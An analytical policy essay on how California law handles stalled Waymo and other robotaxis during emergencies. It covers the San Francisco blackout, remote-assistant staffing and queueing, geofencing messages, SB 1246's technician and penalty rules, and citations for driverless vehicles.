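The 30-second rule was law but not yet in force when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and they wait at the junction until somebody answers.

Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. Some signals failed as early as noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, the assistants fell behind, and some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park or recall its cars. Waymo's *Autonomously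 navigating the real world* (2025), a public statement issued after the power came back, reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The 1,593 figure is a count of stops, almost two per car, although SFCTA and Cortese's office both treat it as a number of vehicles. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve the car. The city counted at least 63 of those retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage.

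The 96% figure doesn't show how long the cars were stopped, since a car that drove on after fifty minutes would count the same as one that drove on after three. The CPUC had asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone corrected them, but Waymo's answer gave no durations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

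San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had more trouble reaching Waymo during the blackout than the company's filing suggests. They called its hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that problems with the robotaxis began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of an uneventful afternoon. City officials also found that the cars had blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a video played at the hearing showed fire engines and city buses stuck behind Waymos. Passengers could not get through to the company either. One man in a stationary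 car told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes and got out.

In the end, Mayor Daniel Lurie personally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company get its cars off the streets, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The mayor's need to bypass the hotline suggests that it worked poorly, and a police sergeant at a blocked junction couldn't do the same without the chief executive's number.

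Waymo apologised at the hearing and, according to SFCTA, explained that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its replies to both the cars and hotline callers. The most important lesson seems to me to be that the event that strands the cars also occupies the people officials would call about them.

Since then, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. It has given hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

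Marking the area looks like the most valuable of these measures because it prevents many requests for help instead of handling them faster. But a map of dark signals is specific to power cuts, and it would not help much after an earthquake or during a wildfire, with cars needing help with rubble, smoke or people in the road. Waymo did not say at the hearing when it would increase its capacity to respond.

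### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to the same June 2026 briefing by the Assembly Committee on Transportation. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although the committee did not know how many cars are on the road at once.

SB 1246 originally required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five cars. For 3,000 cars on the road, Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty at once, and well over 2,000 employees to cover every shift of the week. The evidence before the committee included *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University. Previous estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve. Bogg and Birrell thought the estimates differed because most researchers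 had combined two jobs, watching vehicles and intervening when something goes wrong, and interventions vary widely in length and difficulty. Their study therefore tested only how well people watch vehicles.

According to the committee, the best number of vehicles per person was between five and seven. Awareness and decision-making were best with five, and people could cope with brief surges of up to nine before they began to miss things. They did worse with three vehicles than with five because they micromanaged, mistook normal driving for a fault and took over unnecessarily. Screen design also matters. Participants found too many messages distracting, according to Coventry University, and Bogg and Birrell (2026) report in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions in a later experiment.

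This research is useful, but it does not support a ratio of one to five for Waymo. Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch cars continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants mostly respond when a car requests help. Someone who responds to requests can serve far more cars than someone who has to notice problems. How many more depends on how often cars request help and how long each response takes, so a blackout could leave too few assistants even if there are more than enough on a normal day.

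The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, opposed setting staffing ratios by statute and said the legislature should first see how the 30-second rule works. The committee's staff largely agreed. They argued that a ratio based on today's vehicles would soon be out of date as the cars improve, and that a $5,000 penalty for missing it was too heavy for such a new industry. They recommended deleting the ratio, and SFCTA's summary of the signed law does not include one.

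I think the objection is mostly right. Officials care whether somebody competent answers in time, and a time limit addresses that directly, while a staffing ratio is only a guess at how to achieve it. But a time limit depends on accurate measurement of response times. The DMV sets no minimum number of assistants, but it requires each company to describe how it decides how many to have available.

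### Staff in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas staff came to public attention at a US Senate hearing in February 2026. Representative Buddy Carter then urged the Transportation Secretary to investigate foreign-based remote staff in a letter dated 16 February (Carter, 2026).

The fullest account is *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. It sets out seven companies' answers to 14 questions he sent them on 3 February about their remote staff. Waymo was the only one of the seven to use overseas assistants, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry.

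His report emphasizes communication delays. Messages take an average of 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and its overseas staff, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second would matter little to an officer who wants a car moved, and Waymo's team for dealing with the police is in the United States anyway.

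The licence is a better reason to worry, because an assistant who advises a car at an American junction ought to know American traffic rules, and the car can act on bad advice. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's report does not establish where that assistant was or what licence they held. SB 1246 will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence, but it doesn't seem to cover Waymo's overseas assistants, since they don't drive.

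All seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Without that number, outsiders trying to judge the hotline can't tell whether 70 people are enough.

### How a queue collapses

An invented hotline shows how sensitive the waiting time is to demand. The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real company.

Four people answer the line and each call takes six minutes on average, so together they can handle 40 calls an hour. Calls arrive at random, averaging 20 an hour. Call centres often plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which gives the chance that a caller finds everyone busy. Its inputs are the number of staff, *N*, and the load, *a*, the average number of staff that the calls would keep busy. Here *N* is 4 and *a* is 20 × 6/60 = 2.

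Let *W* = (*a*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*) = 1.33. The chance that a caller has to wait is *W* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + *a*³/3! + *W*) = 1.33/7.67, or about 17%. The chance of still waiting after *t* minutes is 17.4% × e^(−(*N* − *a*)*t*/6), which is 14.7% for half a minute.

Only about 85% of callers reach a person within California's 30-second limit, even though the staff are idle half the time. A fifth person would raise the figure to 95%, and a sixth to nearly 99%. To meet the limit almost every time, a company has to pay people to sit and wait, and managers like to cut that kind of cost.

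With the original four staff, performance falls quickly as calls increase:

| Calls per hour | Answered within 30 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 31 seconds |
| 30 | 53% | 3 minutes |
| 35 | 29% | 9 minutes |
| 40 | no stable figure | grows without limit |

At 40 calls an hour, the load equals the capacity. The staff can never make up the time they lose when calls bunch together, so the queue grows without limit for as long as the demand lasts. At 60 calls an hour, the queue grows by about 20 callers an hour, so someone who called an hour and three-quarters into the surge would find 35 people ahead and wait about 53 minutes. The match with San Francisco's longest wait is a coincidence of the numbers I chose, but the example shows that less than two hours of moderate overload is enough to produce a wait that long.

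Waits in a real emergency are likely to be longer than Erlang C predicts, because the formula assumes that callers act independently and that delays do not create more calls. A blackout prompts many people to call at once. A car waiting for an answer also blocks the street, so more people call about it, and callers who hang up try again later.

An average response time would hide nearly all of this. Suppose the invented hotline takes 20 calls an hour for 30 days, or 14,400 calls, with an average wait of 31 seconds. Then a blackout adds 31 calls that each wait 20 minutes. The monthly average rises to only about 34 seconds, which would not alarm a manager. The share of calls answered within 30 seconds in the worst hour of the month, the longest wait, and the number of callers who hung up would be far more informative. SB 1246 will require quarterly reports on response times, and their value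 will depend largely on whether they show the worst hours separately.

Sharing staff between cities helps somewhat. If two of these four-person hotlines merged, eight people would take 40 calls an hour and answer about 96% within 30 seconds, up from 85%, because the two cities are often busy at different times. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) similarly found, in a model of remote supervision across three counties, that one pooled team needed fewer people than three separate ones. But Waymo's 70 assistants already serve its whole fleet, so it probably already has most of this benefit. Pooling also doesn't help when a software fault stops cars in every city at once.

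### What the person who answers can do

An officer who gets through in ten seconds has gained little if the employee can only apologise. Under the DMV's definitions and section 227.40, a remote assistant can:

- give the car information or advice, such as confirming that it may cross a dark junction;
- give it a new goal or task, such as a different route or a place to pull over;
- tell it to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop;
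- bring it to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there;
- let an official move it, if it has an override system;
- make it move as an official directs.

A remote assistant cannot:

- drive the car in real time, which only a remote driver may do;
- move the car during a traffic stop without an officer's direction;
- do anything to a car that has lost its connection.

The last power on the first list is awkward because an assistant can only ask the software to carry out the official's direction. The companies assured Markey that their software ignores unsafe advice, and Waymo wrote that its system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". That is a sensible safeguard against a careless assistant, but it could be a serious obstacle for a fire captain who wants the car to mount a kerb or drive the wrong way down a closed street, because driving software is built to reject such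 instructions. The DMV's rule does not settle what happens if the software rejects the request.

Remote driving would avoid this problem. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, which is fast enough to clear a junction. But a remote driver with a poor connection may be reacting to a scene that has already changed.

It is also unclear whether the person who answers must be the one with these powers. The statute gives them to "the remote human operator", which appears to mean whoever picks up the telephone. The California DMV rules for driverless testing are looser. They require "remote operations support personnel" to answer, a category that includes customer support and dispatching, and a separate clause requires the company to have staff who can immobilise or move the car. A company could read this as permission to have a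 receptionist answer and then look for an assistant, and on a night like 20 December the officer would then wait in a second queue. The statute should prevail if the two conflict, but the DMV could prevent the dispute by requiring the person who answers to have the powers.

### How a city could test the line

California relies mainly on manufacturers to certify that their emergency lines comply, and the two agencies that could check, the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), divide the work. In 2026 San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's plan to expand there, partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the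 road. CPUC staff had asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and messages to riders, and the CPUC approved the expansion on 14 August.

A written description of a response team is weak evidence that anyone will answer the phone. A city could test this by having its dispatch centre make unannounced calls at random times, including the small hours and Saturday evenings, and record how long a person takes to answer. The caller should say at once that the call is a test, and have some way to prove that they are an official. They could then pick a car that an officer is looking at and ask where it is, what is in front of it, and whether the employee could move it now. The answers would show whether the employee knows what is happening around the car and has any power to act.

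One quick answer would prove very little. A line that meets the limit 85% of the time has a 4% chance of passing 20 test calls in a row, so 20 calls would usually reveal a failure. A line that meets the limit 95% of the time would pass all 20 more than a third of the time, and the city would need about 60 calls to detect a failure as reliably. Making these calls would not be much work if the city spread them over a few months.

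The city can't learn from calls on quiet days how the hotline performs in a surge, so it also needs a drill. Dispatchers, police and fire crews would all call within the same hour, while the company sends its remote staff simulated requests from several hundred stranded cars. The simulated requests are essential because requests from stranded cars slowed the hotline in December. The company would have to cooperate on this part, but the DMV already asks manufacturers to describe how they test their incident plans, for example with simulations and dry runs, and a city could ask to take part. A natural place to start would be the federally funded project on emergency coordination that SFCTA is working on with a neighbouring county, which San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo to join.

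The last test is for a lost mobile network. The December outage knocked out mobile service as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The DMV requires a backup communications network and a description of what the car does if the connection weakens or fails. Several companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to pull over when they can't reach remote staff in time. To test the backup, the company could switch off a car's main connection on a closed street while an officer checks whether someone still answers the voice link within 30 seconds. The company would then switch off the backup too, and the officer would have to move the car using only their training and a printed copy of the interaction plan, since their own phone would probably be dead in a real outage. The city should time this step as well, because moving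 a car took half an hour beside the fire near Redwood City.

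## Moving or stopping driverless vehicles in an emergency

In California, an official who has reached a robotaxi company can tell it to keep its whole fleet out of an area, have remote staff move or stop one car, take over the car's own controls, or wait for someone to tow it away. An instruction to the fleet covers many cars at once but doesn't move a car that has already stalled. A tow truck can move almost any car, but officials have to wait for it to arrive.

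### Cars in the way

In March 2026, about eight minutes after the first emergency call about a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. A dispatcher could have used those minutes to warn robotaxi companies to avoid the street. In Dallas in late May, fire crews instead needed one particular car to move. A Waymo had partly blocked their route to a burning apartment building, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

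In August 2025, an officer needed about 30 minutes to move a driverless car near a grass fire in Redwood City, mainly because the officer had no quick way to drive it. The 30-minute figure comes from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, which was promoting his bill on the subject, SB 1246.

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry about driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to these things "a functional insufficiency". The letter named no companies or incidents. NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to ask for solutions, and Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Claims Journal carried. The problem seems to have continued, judging by the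 November 2026 video of a Waymo trying to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280.

A driverless car that could recognise and respond to flares and cones would need fewer instructions. California's DMV at first proposed detailed requirements for recognising the emergency vehicles of every relevant agency. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it ultimately required only a certificate that the car is designed to detect active emergency vehicles and first responders, and to respond as the Vehicle Code requires. A car may not behave as designed at a chaotic scene, so officials still need ways to direct it from outside.

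### Keeping a fleet out of an area

Geofencing means drawing a boundary on a digital map and programming vehicles to stay on one side of it. Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), lets any "emergency response official" send a manufacturer an emergency geofencing message. The term covers dispatchers, police officers and first responders but is "not limited to" them, so a company would struggle to reject a message based on the sender's job title.

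The statute requires an emergency, which it defines as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A wildfire or a shooting qualifies, but a street fair presumably does not, because the city knows about it in advance.

The message must identify a location by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. A dispatcher can do this quickly, but an address doesn't define the boundary that a geofence needs. If the message gives only an intersection, the statute does not settle whether the company should clear just that intersection or the ten blocks around it. A careful dispatcher will add a radius or name the boundary streets.

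The message must also include an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can extend this duration. The statute does not expressly allow officials to end a geofence early, though they can presumably tell the company that the emergency is over.

Officials may use any "commonly available" means of communication, which seems to include phone calls and email. There is no standard format, shared channel, or procedure for verifying the sender. An official who wants to start sending messages notifies the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary details. A fire department that first gives this notice on the day of a fire may therefore not know where to send a geofencing message.

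The department will also need an arrangement with each company. In June 2026, six companies had permits to test without a driver in California and three had permits to deploy without one, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. A dispatcher may therefore have to send the same message several times at the height of the emergency. A single state address that forwarded each message to every company would be an improvement.

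The DMV originally proposed a stricter rule than it adopted. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), the April draft, defined an "avoidance area" as a place where the operation of autonomous vehicles "is prohibited" until the agency that sent the message allows travel to resume. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), published in January, instead defined it as a place that a manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid, for the initial duration or an extended one. The DMV made the change because commenters objected that the draft went beyond section 38751.

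The new definition weakened the rule. The draft would have prohibited robotaxis from continuing to drive inside the area, but under the final version a company complies by sending the right instruction on time, even if some of its cars are slow to leave.

Geofences also now expire unless an official extends them, whereas the draft would have kept them in force until an official lifted them. If a busy incident commander forgets to extend one, robotaxis can return while crews are still working. The draft's default was safer, because forgetting to lift a geofence would only have kept robotaxis off a safe street and lost the company some fares. The DMV may have conceded more than it had to, since it also has a general power to add requirements it considers necessary for safety, after consulting the Highway Patrol.

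### What the two minutes measure

The company has two minutes after receiving the message to "issue direction to its fleet", but that deadline does not apply to the cars' departure.

According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a manufacturer must direct its fleet "to leave and avoid the area within two minutes". This wording could mean that the manufacturer has two minutes to send the instruction, or that the vehicles have two minutes to leave.

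The difference matters because a car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes. Suppose a fire captain sets a geofence with a half-mile radius around a fire, and the company uses its full two minutes. A robotaxi heading for the fire from 0.8 miles outside the boundary will reach it just as the instruction arrives. One that started half a mile outside will already be a third of a mile inside, most of the way to the fire.

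The cars then have to drive out of the area. A car at the centre, half a mile from the edge, needs a little over a minute at 25 miles an hour, but six minutes in traffic moving at five. The last car could leave the area eight minutes after the company received the message, and the company would still have met its deadline.

The ambulance in Austin was also blocked roughly eight minutes after the first call. California's law does not apply in Texas, but its time limit gives a sense of how early a dispatcher would have had to send a message. If a dispatcher had sent one a minute after the first call, a company working to the Californian limit would have instructed its cars by the third minute, about five minutes before the ambulance was blocked. A message sent in the sixth minute might have reached the cars only as the ambulance met the Waymo. Dispatchers will get the most from geofencing if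 they send the message before they know much about the emergency and accept that some messages will be unnecessary.

A legal deadline for departure would be hard to set fairly, since a robotaxi cannot leave faster than the traffic in front of it. Requiring better information would be easier. From July 2028, under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a manufacturer must acknowledge a geofencing message within two minutes. The acknowledgment confirms to the dispatcher that the message arrived, but not that the cars are leaving. A list of the cars still inside the area after five minutes would be far more useful to an incident commander. Companies should be able to produce one, because section 38751 already requires them to monitor the status of every car on a public road.

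The penalty for ignoring a message is also rather vague. In a statement quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the DMV warns that vehicles that violate a geofence "may be subject to permit restrictions or suspension". The DMV can restrict a permit by, for example, cutting a fleet's hours or requiring a staff member in each car. But the statement refers to vehicles that violate the geofence, whereas the final rule requires the company to send an instruction, so a company whose cars stayed in the area could reply that it had sent one.

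### Directing a single car

A geofence cannot move a car that has stopped working, so the official's next option is the remote employee, who should answer within 30 seconds. Section 38751 requires that employee to be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" would allow a company to offer only the power to immobilise, which would not help a fire engine stuck behind a stationary robotaxi. The legislature can hardly have intended this, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out.

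SB 1246 has the same problem for commercial vehicles that lack manual controls. Remote staff must be able to put such a vehicle into neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it still. But if nobody can relocate the vehicle by these means, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, whichever the official requests.

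Under this part of the law, emergency officials give directions to move or shut down a vehicle, and the company's staff carry them out. Officials therefore depend on the company's telephone line, its staff and its connection to the car. SFCTA summarises the law as enabling "remote vehicle shutdown or movement by emergency officials", although officials cannot control the vehicle remotely themselves.

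The new law is meant to make that connection more reliable. Companies will have to secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their planning, and their remote staff must be able to respond immediately to every call or incident. The staffing duty does not apply if a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off the car. This exception is reasonable because a robotaxi company cannot repair a mobile network. But large emergencies often bring networks down, so crews will need a way to move cars without the company's help.

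### Taking over the controls

A manual override lets someone at the car disconnect the driving software and move the car themselves. If a car has an override, section 38751 requires the manufacturer to give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and to train them to use it. These requirements took effect in July 2026, almost a year after the fire near Redwood City.

The right of access covers "law enforcement and firefighters" and does not mention ambulance crews. Paramedics count as first responders under the DMV's rules, so they can send a geofencing message or ask remote staff to move a car. But under California's law, the ambulance crew in Austin would have had no clear right to get in and drive the Waymo out of the way. SB 1246 does not change this wording. Extending access to ambulance crews would be a simple amendment and would probably save more time than many of the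 harder measures.

The statute also applies only to cars that already have an override. The DMV's draft went further. According to California DMV, manufacturers objected that vehicle equipment is a matter for NHTSA, that vehicles built without manual controls could not comply, and that publishing override instructions could help people misuse them. The DMV limited the requirement to vehicles that have an override system.

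Misuse is a reasonable concern, since a thief or a prankster could also follow published instructions for taking control of an empty car. But if the instructions are secret, an officer who has never seen them may spend half an hour working out what to do. A company could publish the steps and have its remote staff unlock the override after speaking to the officer, though this would fail whenever the car lost its connection.

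Training will matter more as the number of designs grows. The DMV first proposed that manufacturers review their training for crews every quarter, but later changed this to once a year. From July 2028 California's police training commission will set uniform guidelines for override training and certify each manufacturer's materials. It must also create a voluntary course on driverless vehicles for police officers. An officer who encounters a stalled robotaxi once a year will probably remember one standard procedure better than a different one for each company.

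### Sending a technician or a tow truck

When nobody can move a driverless car remotely or from inside, someone has to come and retrieve it. Companies had no legal duty to provide this help at the scene when *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) argued for SB 1246 on behalf of California's cities. The DMV had considered making companies disclose how many people they had to retrieve vehicles, where they were and how quickly they could respond. It dropped the idea after companies said the information changed too often.

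Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. Companies will then have to dispatch a "local incident technician" immediately in either of two situations:

- The company learns that one of its cars has crashed, stalled or otherwise caused an obstruction or hazard that needs someone at the scene.
- An emergency official or a 911 dispatch centre asks for a technician.

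The technician must be authorized to deal with officials on the company's behalf and able to drive or tow the car away. For this purpose, the law's definition of an emergency official also includes traffic and parking enforcement staff, who are often the first to find a stalled robotaxi.

The law also covers failures of software, communications, navigation or other systems that a company's cars share. If such a failure disables a substantial number of the cars in one area and could create a hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. An earlier version would have applied to any event that affected "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that this might overwhelm dispatchers with notices about minor faults, and the final wording is narrower.

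The new definition probably covers a repeat of San Francisco's blackout, because the cars waited at dark junctions for answers from a shared team of remote assistants. A company could still argue that the problem began with a substation fire, not with its own systems.

Companies must send the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled obstructions and officials' requests. The DMV will publish summary figures for each manufacturer. This should at least let cities compare companies, which they cannot easily do now.

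City attorneys and county counsel can sue over two kinds of violation. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each breach of the duties to send technicians and report large failures, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

The larger penalty is weaker than it sounds because the clock starts when an officer requests a technician, not when the obstruction begins. If the officer first spends 20 minutes trying to solve the problem with a remote assistant, those minutes do not count. This gives officers a reason to request a technician at once, even when they expect the remote assistant to succeed.

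None of the incidents in Austin, Dallas and Redwood City would clearly have led to the $10,000 penalty. The ambulance in Austin took another route, the car in Dallas only partly blocked the road, and the officer near Redwood City moved the car after about half an hour. A five-minute delay can be disastrous for someone with a gunshot wound, but the company would pay nothing for it under this provision. The penalty is aimed mainly at companies that abandon a car for a long time.

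### What the legislature removed

SB 1246 was much tougher when Cortese's colleagues first considered it. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the March 2026 version, which differs from the signed law in these respects:

| Subject | March 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | At the scene within 10 minutes | Dispatched immediately; the DMV to issue guidelines on arrival times |
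| Clearing an obstruction | Within 5 minutes if the car can drive, or 30 if it needs staff or a tow | No general deadline |
| Remote staffing | At least one person for every three cars | No ratio |
| Manual controls | An emergency steering wheel in every commercial car | Remote powers over cars without manual controls |
| Ordinary obstructions | $1,000 after 5 minutes, $5,000 after 30 | No penalty for the obstruction itself |
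| Obstructing emergency crews | $10,000, with no 30-minute allowance | Up to $10,000, after 30 minutes |
| Repeated violations | Three could cost a company its permit or part of its fleet | No equivalent |

The 30-minute allowance seems the most important of these changes. The original penalty for obstructing emergency crews could have applied to a short blockage, the kind that most often threatens a patient or a burning building. A better compromise might have been a small penalty that began after a few minutes and rose with the delay.

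### Travel times and missing steering wheels

The industry's best argument against the original bill was that nobody can guarantee how long a technician will take to arrive. Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits, and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. Assembly Committee on Transportation staff agreed that a fixed limit was unreasonable, noting that police recorded 194,547 crashes in the state in 2023, any of which could have delayed a technician. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected more generally to "rigid, prescriptive rules".

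The remote highway example is convincing, but the commute example is less so. People commute between wherever they live and work, whereas a company can choose where to operate its cars and where to station its technicians, as ambulance services do with their crews. If its technicians cannot reach part of a city in a reasonable time, that is a reason to add technicians or shrink the service area.

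The signed law handles this fairly well. The DMV's guidelines must consider geography, traffic, the severity of the incident and the size of the local fleet, including whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. A court may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control when it sets a penalty. The law's effect now depends largely on how demanding the guidelines are, and the DMV has until July 2028 to write them.

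In July, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance also questioned the requirement that a contractor have at least 50 technicians. It called the threshold "seemingly arbitrary", since a small towing firm nearby might arrive sooner. The final version also allows contractors that use tow operators who already have an arrangement with the Highway Patrol, local police or a transport department. That should help, because those operators already know how to work at an emergency scene.

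Vehicles without steering wheels are harder to move. Waymo's cars have a manual override, but Zoox builds vehicles with no steering wheel for an officer to use. The law lets Zoox rely on remote staff who can put the vehicle into neutral. A few firefighters could then push it aside on a flat street, but on a steep San Francisco hill they might lose control of it and would be wiser to wait for a tow. If the vehicle had lost its connection, remote staff could not put it into neutral.

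An emergency steering wheel would have dealt with some of these cases but would have forced Zoox to redesign its vehicle. A simpler solution might be a protected exterior switch that releases the brakes and lets crews steer the wheels at walking pace. California probably could not require one.

### Federal limits on state rules

Federal law generally prevents states from setting vehicle safety standards that are inconsistent with national ones. This pre-emption is the main legal threat to California's rules on what a car must contain. Assembly Committee on Transportation staff thought it unusual for the Highway Patrol to set design parameters for an override system, as an earlier version of SB 1246 proposed. Inside Global Tech suggests that even the existing requirement for a two-way voice device may encroach on NHTSA's authority. California's Vehicle Code also provides that NHTSA's regulations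 supersede the state's driverless vehicle rules where they conflict.

Rules about how a company operates its cars seem less likely to be preempted by federal law. SB 1246 describes licensing drivers and controlling traffic as traditional state powers, and a duty to answer the phone or send a technician does not change how anyone builds a car. Geofencing probably belongs in the same category, because a police officer can already close a street to human drivers. The neutral requirement is more likely to be preempted because it concerns what the vehicle can do, and the DMV must refuse to let a company deploy any vehicle that does not comply.

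Congress could remove this distinction. The SELF DRIVE Act (HR 7390), introduced in the House in February 2026, would create a national framework for driverless vehicles and allow some to have no manual controls. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April expressly pre-empted all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. If Congress passed that version, California might lose its geofencing and technician rules along with its equipment rules. The committee considered the bill's passage speculative and concluded that pre-emption was not an obstacle for the time being.

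A national standard for equipment makes sense because it is impractical for a manufacturer to build a different vehicle for each state. Removing a city's power to keep robotaxis away from a fire would be much harder to justify unless Congress replaced it with an equivalent.

### When stopping makes things worse

A driverless car that stops as a precaution can block an ambulance that needs the lane. Engineers have designed the software to stop the car because that seems cautious, but the "minimal risk condition" it falls back to is meant only to reduce the risk of a crash.

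A driverless car should stop immediately if it is about to drive over a fire hose or into a police standoff. Robotaxis have done both, according to SEIU, the union that sponsored SB 1246. An immediate stop is usually wrong on a narrow street that fire engines need, at a junction or beside a spreading fire. Stopping a whole fleet at once would be worse, because it would deliberately cause what happened during San Francisco's blackout, when cars stalled.

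California's geofencing message avoids this mistake because it tells cars to leave or avoid an area rather than stop where they are. But in a wildfire, dozens of empty robotaxis could join the queue of residents on the only road out, when it might be better for them to pull into a car park and stay there. The statute also makes no exception for a robotaxi on its way to collect someone who has no other means of escape. A dispatcher can describe the area in a way that leaves an evacuation route open, but the law provides no standard way to tell cars to park off the road or to finish collecting passengers first.

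For a single car, the person at the scene is usually the best judge of what it should do. A firefighter can see whether the kerb is clear, whether the hose is about to cross the lane and whether a passenger is still in the back seat. The remote employee may see most of this through the cameras, but smoke can block the view. An official will get a better result by telling the company where the car should go, and whether anyone needs to get out first, than by only telling it to stop the car.

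## Citing a driverless vehicle for a traffic violation

A citation is meant to reduce bad driving over time by attaching a consequence to it, while clearing a robotaxi from a fire scene solves only the immediate problem.

Parking tickets already worked on driverless cars because they are civil fines on a vehicle, and the registered owner owes the money regardless of who, if anyone, was driving. In Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026), a spokesman for Austin's transport department called parking tickets the more straightforward kind to issue to an automated vehicle.

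A moving violation, such as running a red light, is an accusation about how somebody drove, so the San Bruno officers needed a driver to cite. A parking violation doesn't require identifying the driver, because a badly parked car proves the offence whoever left it there. This distinction makes sense with human drivers, since a car's owner may not have been driving when it ran the red light. It makes much less sense for a robotaxi, because the company that owns the car also supplies the driver.

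### California's notice of noncompliance

The California legislature addressed this problem with AB 1777, the 2024 law that also led to the 30-second emergency line and the geofencing message. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The California DMV describes the procedure in a memo to the industry, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), and the California State Assembly describes it in a briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

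1. The officer stops the car and may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer fills in the alleged violation, the number plate, and the date, time and place, and confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged.
3. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who has come to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the address in the company's first responder interaction plan.
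4. The manufacturer forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review, which requires a reasonable belief that the car's driving put other people at risk of injury.
5. The DMV reviews the incident. It can ask for video from the start of the stop and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

The officers in San Bruno could now do all of this for the same U-turn, without a signature or an arrest. If a remote driver had been steering, however, the notice presumably would not apply, and the officers would again have to look for a human to cite, possibly in another state.

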